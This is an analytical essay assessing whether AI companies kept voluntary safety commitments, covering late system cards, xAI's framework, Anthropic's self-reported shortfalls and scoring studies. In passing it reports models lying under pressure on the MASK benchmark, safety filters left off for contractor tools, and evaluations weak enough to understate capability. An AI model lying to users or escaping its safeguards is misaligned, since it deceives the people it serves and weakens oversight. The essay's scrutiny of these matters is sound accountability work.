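The online argument then turned to whether the companies should have spoken up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have known that people in government believed in the promise. If a company keeps quiet in that situation and later points out that it never technically agreed to anything, it gets the goodwill of a promise without having to keep it.

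Others replied that a company can't be responsible for rebutting every rumour about itself, but accepted a narrower duty not to be deliberately ambiguous to look committed. The companies also had practical reasons for silence. They were negotiating with the institute over what access to give, and a correction would have meant publicly contradicting the prime minister.

Those reasons explain some tact in November 2023 better than they explain the April 2024 replies. By then a reporter was asking about the subject directly, and Clark and Clegg could simply have said "we never agreed to that." Perhaps they didn't because they thought their companies had agreed to something. Politico may also have left out part of what they said.

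How much a company should do about a mistaken belief depends on who holds it, whether the company helped to create it, and what people are likely to do because of it. A company can usually ignore a rumour on a forum, but here ministers were telling Parliament about a meeting that the companies had attended. In a hearing published by UK Parliament, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the government did not plan an AI bill in that parliamentary session, and in the same answer cited "that landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". She was presenting the agreement to MPs as part of Britain's alternative to a law, so a company that knew it had made no such agreement had good reason to say so.

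Critics have a responsibility here too, because accusing companies of breaking promises they never made weakens the incentive to keep real ones. Suppose one company promises the institute early access and delays a launch to provide it, while another promises nothing and launches on time. If critics still accuse the second company of breaking a promise, it learns that they don't look closely at what companies said. It may then expect little credit for making and keeping a promise, and may avoid the next summit in case someone treats its attendance as a pledge. Critics who can show only that a company did not correct the belief that it had made a promise should accuse it only of that.

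### Anthropic and the frontier

The dispute about Anthropic rests mostly on private conversations. The investor Dustin Moskovitz got the impression of a commitment from Amodei, and so did the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who said he had discussed the matter with Amodei at some length in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for somebody else to move first. Other people said that Anthropic employees, whom they did not name, had told them much the same.

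Anthropic's first releases were consistent with this. Claude 2 could take in longer texts than its rivals but was otherwise weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then, in March 2024, the company released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. It also planned frequent updates over the following months.

There is little public evidence of a promise. Critics often cited an Anthropic blog post in which the company said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." That line describes a wish, and it doesn't mention product launches.

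Some defenders argued that Claude 3 was at most slightly better than GPT-4, so Anthropic had not "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. This might excuse the March launch, but it would be a weaker defense of a later model that was clearly ahead. Others thought Anthropic had intended to stay behind but changed its mind in late 2022 or early 2023, around the time ChatGPT set off a race. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published before Claude 3, ties the company's pace to its safety measures, and a close reader could have seen that it does not require the company to trail its rivals.

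Another defence was that safety-minded listeners had heard what they hoped to hear. One long-standing member of the AI safety community said they had basically never come across the supposed promise before the Claude 3 launch. But Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, both got the same idea from the same man. If it was a misunderstanding, it helped Anthropic by making the company more attractive to people who worried about an AI race.

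Critics also cited a paraphrase of Anthropic's pitch to other investors, in which the company apparently hoped to gain a lead that no one could close. The two accounts could both be true, because a company can keep its best model to itself and sell a weaker one. But investors who heard different accounts would have had very different ideas of the company.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3. It argues that OpenAI would have great power over prices if it alone had the clearly best model, whereas several comparable companies would split the available investment and face more competition later. This may be a good argument for the release, but it doesn't help settle whether Amodei had led Moskovitz to expect something else.

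On the public record, Anthropic did not break a commitment. Whether it is answerable for anything said in private depends on what Amodei told Moskovitz and when. If they spoke in 2022, he may have honestly described a plan that later changed, but his words would be much harder to excuse if the company had already decided to compete at the frontier. Critics asked Anthropic to say plainly whether it had ever meant to stay behind the frontier, and several complained that it did not answer plainly.

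### What people expect and what speakers imply

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind people because of the expectations they knowingly create, whether or not anyone uses the word "promise". His main principle applies when a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect that the speaker will do something, knows the listener wants to be sure of it, and speaks in order to assure them. Both must also understand that this is happening. The speaker is then obliged to do it unless the listener releases them or there is some special justification, even if the listener has lost nothing by relying on the assurance.

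Scanlon adds weaker duties for cases that fall short of this. People should take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations that could cause them significant loss. Someone who has done so, even through carelessness, should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough.

If Amodei told Moskovitz that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and said it to reassure him, then on Scanlon's account he gave a binding assurance, even if nothing was published. He owed it to Moskovitz, who could have waived it. It is much less clear that he owed anything to strangers who later read about the conversation. If he was only describing the company's current thinking, Anthropic was free to change course. But if it had reason to believe Moskovitz was relying on what he heard, it should have warned him before the launch, and ideally before he invested on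 that basis.

The main principle has less force in the Bletchley case, because most of the public expectation came from Sunak and his officials. The government can't easily complain that the companies misled it about a text it published itself. But MPs and the public had to rely on what ministers told them, and the companies had lent their names to the event. A company that knew the ministers were wrong would have owed MPs and the public a correction, but not access to its models.

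Scanlon's account depends on what the speaker led people to expect, which is often more than the literal words. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant, and they fill in what the speaker must have meant. In one of his examples, a man beside a stationary car says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implies, without saying, that the garage is open. He could cancel the implication by adding that it might be closed.

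Suppose an investor who worries about an AI race asks a chief executive about his strategy, and he answers that the company does not want to push the frontier. The investor will naturally take this as a guide to what the company will release. The chief executive could cancel that implication by adding "unless our competitors force us to". If he doesn't, it won't help him much to point out later that he never literally said what the company would release. But he has implied only an intention, and turning that into a promise takes something more, such as an effort to give the investor certainty.

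Grice's reasoning favours the companies on the Bletchley statement. He thought listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the occasion calls for, so a conspicuously weak statement suggests that the speaker could not make a stronger one. British officials badly wanted to announce access to new models. If the companies had agreed in writing to provide it, the officials would hardly have settled for saying that everyone "recognised the importance" of collaboration. A careful reader should therefore have doubted that the companies had made a firm promise. Someone who heard only Sunak's speech would reasonably have concluded that they had, but the companies did not give that speech.

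### How to refuse properly

A company can avoid most of this trouble by refusing openly and giving its reasons. Clegg came fairly close when he argued that an American company should deal mainly with the American institute. People could disagree with that, point out, as the Center for AI Safety did, that the two governments had agreed to collaborate on testing, or ask whether Meta was giving the American institute the access it had not given the British one. Clark's answer was less useful because, in the part critics quoted, he named neither the difficulty nor anything that would remove it.

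Meta refused more clearly in July 2025, when it declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nobody could reasonably believe after that that it had promised to follow the code. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, wrote publicly that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not say which measures he meant, but critics could check his claim by comparing the code with the Act.

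A sufficient explanation can be short. The company should name the safety step and say whether it has ever promised, in public or in private, to take it. If people believe it has, the company should tell them where they are mistaken or what has changed. Its reason for refusing should be specific enough for an outsider to check or dispute. The company should also say what it is doing instead and what would make it reconsider. Withdrawing a written promise takes more than this, because people had a text to rely on.

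Secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving all of this out, because a company that can't discuss an unreleased model can still say whether it agreed to share one. In April 2024, Anthropic could have said, if it was true, that it had not agreed at Bletchley to give the institute its models before release. It could also have said that it was willing to do so, which terms were still unsettled, and who would test its next model if they weren't settled in time.

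## Which commitments have been broken, and how strong is the evidence?

Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all made written promises before the disputes described here, and most of the relevant dates are public. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a company delivered something late or not at all, but harder to show that it broke its word, mainly because the promises rarely include a deadline.

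### Google's late model card

Google had already promised in the White House commitments to publish safety reports on its models. According to Fortune (2025), it also promised at Seoul to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had helped test them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. A week later a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card when Fortune (2025) covered the delay on 9 April. It published one on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, the card did not mention outside testers.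 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April, but did not name them then or in the technical reports it published over the next two months.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It also said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The public therefore learned the name of one tester from a press statement five months after the model's release.

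The card's release date is undisputed, but people disagree about whether three weeks is too long. Neither text sets a time limit, so on the lenient reading Google met its obligation by producing a report. On the strict reading the report was due with the model, because customers need it to decide whether to use the model. Google could also argue that the March version was only "Experimental", but PauseAI describes the "Preview" version that got the card as essentially the same model. PauseAI says that the late first report violated "the spirit" of one Seoul commitment, and that Google explicitly violated another by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing. Google did name the British institute in August, and the text sets no deadline for that either. The verdict is *dependent on the reading*. The strict reading better fits the purpose of the reports, but the lawmakers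 were too confident.

A 2026 dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer, concerns testing as well as paperwork. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher, writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe to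 launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers, plausibly, that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. That would mean the public used an unannounced model for seven days with only its predecessor's evaluations available. The passage she quotes requires Google to evaluate an update but doesn't mention publishing the results, and Google says it did evaluate. Without the results or their dates, it is impossible to check whether Google broke this commitment.

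### OpenAI's late and missing system cards

OpenAI had made the same reporting promises as Google. On 2 February 2025 it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the system card on 25 February, after subscribers had been using the tool for about three weeks. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its safety testing before the launch, so the delay seems to have affected only what outsiders could read. Fortune cited the episode alongside Google's as a sign that companies were backsliding. The verdict on OpenAI is the same as the one on Google, for the same reason.

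OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said there would not be one because the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

That answer fits the promise OpenAI signed fairly well. The July 2023 text covers only models beyond the industry frontier, and by April 2025 the frontier included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own reasoning models. Even the broader September 2023 wording probably would not have covered GPT-4.1, which was not OpenAI's best model. A strict reader could argue that the July text gives GPT-4 as an example of the frontier, so any model clearly better than GPT-4 is permanently in scope. OpenAI did advertise large gains for GPT-4.1, including that paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time, but those were gains over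 its own older model, not over the rest of the industry.

The verdict is again *dependent on the reading*, but the lenient reading is clearly better here. Critics had reason to be annoyed, because OpenAI usually published cards and people had come to rely on them. OpenAI did at least explain why it was making an exception.

OpenAI partly closed the gap about a month later, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and safety results were available. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where it trailed the smaller GPT-4o-mini. That information might have been useful to businesses building products on GPT-4.1 in April. For GPT-5, OpenAI put evaluations of the lesser versions in an appendix to the main system card, which seems sensible for models that don't need their own cards.

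By 2026 the main complaint about OpenAI concerned the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler were among those who found the framework's wording unambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. He has a point, but whether OpenAI committed a violation still depends on how one reads the framework.

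### xAI's framework and its first test

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI's safety framework was due before the French summit of February 2025. The company published a draft that month, which Gallagher described as largely placeholders. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too. xAI published a fuller framework in August, three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. It does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

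The document was already due, even if xAI's May date for finishing it was only a plan. xAI had published a draft in February, but nobody could learn from its placeholders which risks the company would refuse to take, and that was the main thing the Seoul signatories had promised to write down. If Gallagher describes the draft fairly, xAI did not meet the commitment even on the lenient reading, and the verdict is *broken*. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories had fallen short by the time of the French summit.

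xAI has since closed the gap, at least in its written framework, which it updated on 30 December 2025 and presents as complying with SB 53 (xAI, 2025).

xAI's handling of the August version is more worrying than the delay. In that version, the company set an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. Gallagher writes that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

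This point has some merit, since people don't usually ask a coding tool for its opinions. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with such tools, because they act on a user's behalf, often with little supervision. The rule as she reports it contains no exception for coding models, and xAI could easily have written one the week before. The verdict is *broken*, though it relies on a critic's summary of the rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. An outsider can't tell whether that was a small success for the rule or a sign that xAI was aiming for the number.

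xAI also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. It had never joined the White House commitments, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but it had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities. It published a model card in August, so this case resembles Google's, with a longer delay. In July 2026 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place down to seventh and gave it a failing grade, although that grade covers much more than whether the company keeps its promises.

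### Bug bounties and self-replication tests

The White House text on rewarding outsiders who report flaws gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a flaw, but it allows a company to add AI systems to its existing bug bounty instead.

OpenAI started a bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the White House commitments. It paid for ordinary security flaws but excluded problems with the models themselves, such as persuading ChatGPT to say something dangerous. OpenAI said such problems are not separate bugs that someone can directly fix. The exclusion was still in place a year after the signing, when Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported it as a failure to meet the commitment.

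In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, generally a harsh critic of the companies' record, says the language was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". That seems right. The text gives unsafe behaviour as an example, so a bounty that excludes it fails on a strict reading. On a lenient reading, the programme complies because it covered ChatGPT, which was an AI system. The verdict is *dependent on the reading*, but the strict reading is better, because a promise about AI that an ordinary website bounty could satisfy would hardly have been worth announcing at the White House.

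Other companies had similar gaps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google's programme accepts reports of stolen models and extracted training data but excludes jailbreaks, and Meta's covers only privacy and security issues. The institute found only a one-off scheme at OpenAI, from December 2024, which gave safety researchers early access to models but had no announced payments.

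OpenAI narrowed its gap in March 2026, more than two and a half years after signing, by launching a public Safety Bug Bounty. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) lists its scope as AI agent risks, leaks of proprietary information, and account and platform integrity. Researchers can now report harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI also runs occasional private campaigns.

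In the same White House text, Meta and the other companies agreed to pay attention to whether models can copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it did not specifically test for this, but that it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. This admission is good evidence of what Meta did, but it doesn't establish that Meta broke the promise, which covered only models beyond the industry frontier. It is doubtful that Meta had released one by then. If the promise did apply, whether Meta broke it depends on whether testing for a precursor is enough. Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth overall in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but that doesn't show whether it kept this promise.

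### What Anthropic reported about itself

Journalists and watchdogs found all the gaps above. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own. It had reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and, in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), said it had found a small number of cases where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements. Anthropic (2026) gives the details on the page where it logs changes to the policy:

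- The policy called for evaluations every three months, and the latest set was three days late.
- Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold buffer, a safety margin meant to ensure that a test gives warning well before a model becomes dangerous.

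Anthropic said all four posed minimal risk. It had used the extra three days to improve the evaluations, and it considered the new autonomy tasks better than the placeholders. It also thought the weaker tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated a model.

The late evaluations are a *broken* commitment, as the company admits, but an extremely minor one. The change of autonomy tasks is *dependent on the reading*, because Anthropic says the old policy was ambiguous about whether it needed an update. Some outside readers considered the change more than a technicality because they thought a 50% pass rate on the original tasks automatically triggered stronger safeguards. The last two shortfalls are also *broken* commitments by the company's admission, and they matter more than the first. If a company doesn't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do, the model looks safer than it is,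 and every later decision under the framework relies on that result.

Anthropic made most of the repairs by changing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. It also said it had begun tracking gaps in its testing techniques. There is a reasonable case for the longer interval, because the old one had led teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly. Still, some of the requirements became easier, and a reader who checks only whether Anthropic now meets them will miss this.

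Without the self-report, outsiders would not have known any of this, because system cards tend to leave out the dates of internal tests and the techniques used in them. An admission against a company's own interest is strong evidence, much stronger than an anonymous complaint. But the company chooses what to look for, decides how serious any breach was, and can report only what it has noticed.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. These classifiers are separate models that block requests for help with things like biological weapons. The gap was apparently in the tools used by Anthropic's contractors, and The Next Web reported its scale in the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic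 raised its earlier assessment of this kind of risk, but still rated it no higher than "low".

These filters were part of the safeguards Anthropic had adopted for its more dangerous models, so on the strict reading it broke its promise for most of a year. The lenient reading relies on an October 2024 exception that requires only access controls and monitoring for internal users and sufficiently trusted outsiders. Contractors might qualify if Anthropic was monitoring them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also says the company will keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or track and report any deviations. Anthropic did report this one, but it could hardly have tracked a gap that nobody had noticed. The verdict is *dependent on the reading*, and the strict reading is stronger.

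Outside reviewers can test a company's conclusions as well as its candour. One section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude automating research. METR reviewed that section with access to some non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but readers of the report alone would have had only Anthropic's judgement that the argument was sound.

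For the August report, Anthropic had an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, write a review and gave it access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not. When staff report a breach of the policy and Anthropic finds that it happened and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell its board, but it only "may" tell the public.

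### When was the Mythos risk discussion due?

One 2026 accusation against Anthropic came from outside the company. The version of the policy in force that spring required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

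Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published its risk discussion on 7 April, the day it announced the model. By then, some partner companies had been using Mythos for several weeks to look for security holes. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this early access was already a public deployment, so the discussion was probably late. The post expresses much less confidence about the 30-day rule.

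In the system card, Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule when explaining why it was publishing a risk discussion on 7 April. If giving access to a few dozen selected organisations triggered the rule in April, it is hard to see why giving it to a dozen large companies in March did not. This weakens the obvious defence that "public" means the general public, who could not use Mythos even after the announcement. One commenter made that argument under the post, though others were not convinced. However, the evidence from the system card is a single paragraph, which may just be carelessly drafted.

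The 30-day rule is even harder to apply, because the 30 days start when Anthropic "determines" that a model qualifies, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Mythos was "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the difference was significant.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the accusation. The verdict is *dependent on the reading* for the first rule and *impossible to check* for the second. In February the company had published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised a few months earlier, so this case doesn't show that the company generally ignores such deadlines. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still doesn't define a public deployment or say when the internal determination has to happen, so the same argument could start again with the next model.

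### Late documents and missing safeguards

The evidence is often strongest for the least dangerous failures. Anyone can see the date on a model card, but few people outside a company know whether a filter was running or how carefully a model was tested. For example, Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. No commitment sets a minimum time for testing, so the evidence for a broken promise is weak, but a rushed test could easily matter more than a model card published three weeks late.

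In the table below, "evidence" means evidence that the company broke its promise, which can be weak even when everyone agrees on the facts. "Consequence" is a judgement about how much the failure could have weakened protection against serious harm. None of these cases is known to have caused a catastrophe or come close to one. The cases with the strongest evidence come first. Where the evidence is about equal, those with the greatest consequence come first.

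| Case | Verdict | Evidence | Consequence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weak testing techniques and missing buffer, 2024 | Broken, by admission | Strong | Medium | Gaps tracked; buffer rule replaced |
| Anthropic: evaluations three days late, 2024 | Broken, by admission | Strong | Very low | Interval extended to six months |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 over the lying threshold, 2025 | Broken, on a critic's account of the rule | Fairly strong | Medium | A later model scored just under the limit |
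| xAI: late framework, 2025 | Broken | Fairly strong | Medium | Fuller version in August 2025, updated in December |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | High | OpenAI promised clearer wording |
| Anthropic: contractors' tools without filters, disclosed 2026 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | Medium to high | Disclosed after eleven months |
| OpenAI: bug bounty without model problems, from 2023 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | Low to medium | Partly closed in March 2026 |
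| Anthropic: timing of the Mythos risk discussion, 2026 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | Low to medium | Published; key terms still undefined |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | Low | Published after 22 days |
| OpenAI: deep research system card, 2025 | Dependent on the reading | Medium | Low | Published after 23 days |
| OpenAI: 20% compute pledge, 2023 | Impossible to check | Weak | Possibly high | Runs until July 2027 |
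| OpenAI: one-week test of GPT-4o, 2024 | Impossible to check | Weak | Possibly high | No commitment sets a minimum time |
| Google: Deep Think evaluations, 2026 | Impossible to check | Weak | Possibly medium | Gemini 3.1 Pro card came a week later |
| Meta: no specific self-replication test, 2024 | Dependent on the reading | Weak | Low to medium | Unresolved |
| OpenAI: no system card for GPT-4.1, 2025 | Dependent on the reading | Weak | Low | Some safety results available a month later |

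## How often do companies keep their promises, and does scoring them discourage promising?

A list of public disputes can't show how often companies keep their promises, because it includes only the cases somebody complained about. Two breaches could be two out of three promises or two out of two hundred. Calculating the rate requires listing every promise and checking each one, including those nobody disputed.

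Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring how well companies kept the White House commitments. They checked all sixteen signatories (seven from July 2023, eight from that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024) for evidence that each had done what it agreed to do. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies averaged 17% on securing model weights.

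Because of how the researchers built the scores, they don't support the conclusion that AI companies keep about half their promises.

### From yes-or-no answers to a percentage

The White House text rarely sets a threshold for meeting a commitment, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, with two to seven per commitment. As evidence, they used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies, and they ran an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They left out leaks and journalism, partly so that each company would control its own score.

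Two of the four researchers then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each. When the two disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score.

The commitment to public reporting has seven indicators. Here is how four of the companies did:

| Has the company reported... | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
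| capabilities? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| limitations? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| appropriate uses? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| inappropriate uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| safety evaluations? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| societal risks? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| results of adversarial testing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 7/7 = 100% | 5/7 = 71% | 5/7 = 71% | 1/7 = 14% |

Microsoft and OpenAI get the same percentage for quite different gaps. Microsoft had published safety results for its flagship model, Phi-4, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it lost the point for safety evaluations. OpenAI had published results on these weapons for its o1 model, but lost points because its system card didn't describe the model's limitations comprehensively and its usage policies listed only prohibited uses. Someone worried about bioweapons would consider Microsoft's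 gap much worse.

The overall score is the number of yeses across 30 indicators. OpenAI got 25 and Anthropic 24, so one answer separates the top two companies. Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting (seven indicators) has three and a half times the weight of rewarding outsiders who report flaws (two indicators). Reporting has more indicators because the White House's paragraph on it contained more separate items, not because the White House said it was more important. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would drop by about four points, and Anthropic would fall from 80% to 77%.

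### What the 52% leaves out

The main difficulty is that the researchers scored silence as a "no", which they acknowledge. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish much, so a company could keep most of the others in private and get no credit. The problem is worst for model weights, because a detailed account of the security measures could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero on securing weights, and some may have had good security that they didn't discuss. The researchers point out that for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn a "yes", so the others could probably say more without much danger. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the silent companies had left their weights unprotected.

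Some commitments also don't apply to some signatories. Fourteen companies got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them got the points by default because they made no audio or image models. Apple's total score across all 30 indicators was also four points. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

A debatable default for one company, Palantir, moves the study's most alarming figure, the average score for securing weights, by six percentage points. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir didn't develop frontier models, and in one version of their detailed tables they gave it all three points. The average for the sixteen companies is 23% with those points, and 17% only if Palantir gets zero.

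In other places the scoring is probably too generous. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws because it had expanded its bug bounty to cover model issues, but journalists were still reporting in July 2024 that the bounty excluded them. The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when they were doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

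The two coders agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no answers (75.6%) before discussing them. That is decent but not impressive, since two people who said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the answers. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. They published the reason for every final score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

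The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, about 25 points more than the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the July signatories' businesses better. Inflection's score supports that explanation. It signed in July but scored only 37%, while the other six July signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74%.

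Those six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership counts as evidence that a company shares information about risks, which is worth up to two points, or about seven percentage points. Members lead the other companies by 34 percentage points, so most of the lead must have other causes.

Even a fully accurate score would not show whether the promises changed what the companies did. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, but they had obvious commercial reasons to do that without White House prompting. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The study doesn't measure what the companies would have done if they had never signed, which would be hard to do.

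### Two reviews with different rules

The Midas Project set a stricter test, under which a company passed only if it had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, it reported that ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had fallen short. Under this test, a company missing one component fails, as does a company with no framework at all.

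The group's harsh letter grades capture some of the difference. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, even though six companies had fulfilled every component. The group found that even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds that didn't cover everything they should. A company could therefore keep the whole promise and still produce a mediocre document, which is as much a fault of the promise as of the company.

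The best comparison outside frontier safety is a pledge about elections. In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at a security conference in Munich with eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated election content. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an assessment of what they had done. The centre had praised the accord when it was signed, but had also asked how anyone could tell whether it was more than public relations.

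The 27 companies had three chances to report. About 85% gave some answer when Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half contributed to the September updates on the accord's website, and only twelve replied when the Brennan Center asked all of them for more information in December. Across the three rounds, the companies that reported addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

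Wang and colleagues looked for evidence, while the Brennan Center accepted the companies' own accounts and kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. It also marked a commitment "not applicable" if it made no sense for a company, so ARM, which designs processors, neither gained nor lost points for having no policy on deceptive posts. That seems fairer than awarding points by default. Even with this generous scoring, many answers earned only partial credit. The social network X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't name a specific mechanism. Google gave details such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

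One of the eight election commitments was transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing failed to keep at least that one. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise here than in the White House study. But the 66.4% figure measures how many subjects the companies mentioned when asked, so comparing it with the 52% doesn't show that companies keep election promises better than safety promises.

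### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader than any of these reviews. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. Only some of the indicators concern promises; others cover safety benchmark scores, whistleblower protections, research output and military work. The grades are therefore mostly judgements of what companies do, and a C+ does not measure the share of promises a company has kept.

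The results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 were:

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. In the new edition it missed a C+ by 0.02 on the usual American scale, though one passage still lists its grade as a C+. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-.

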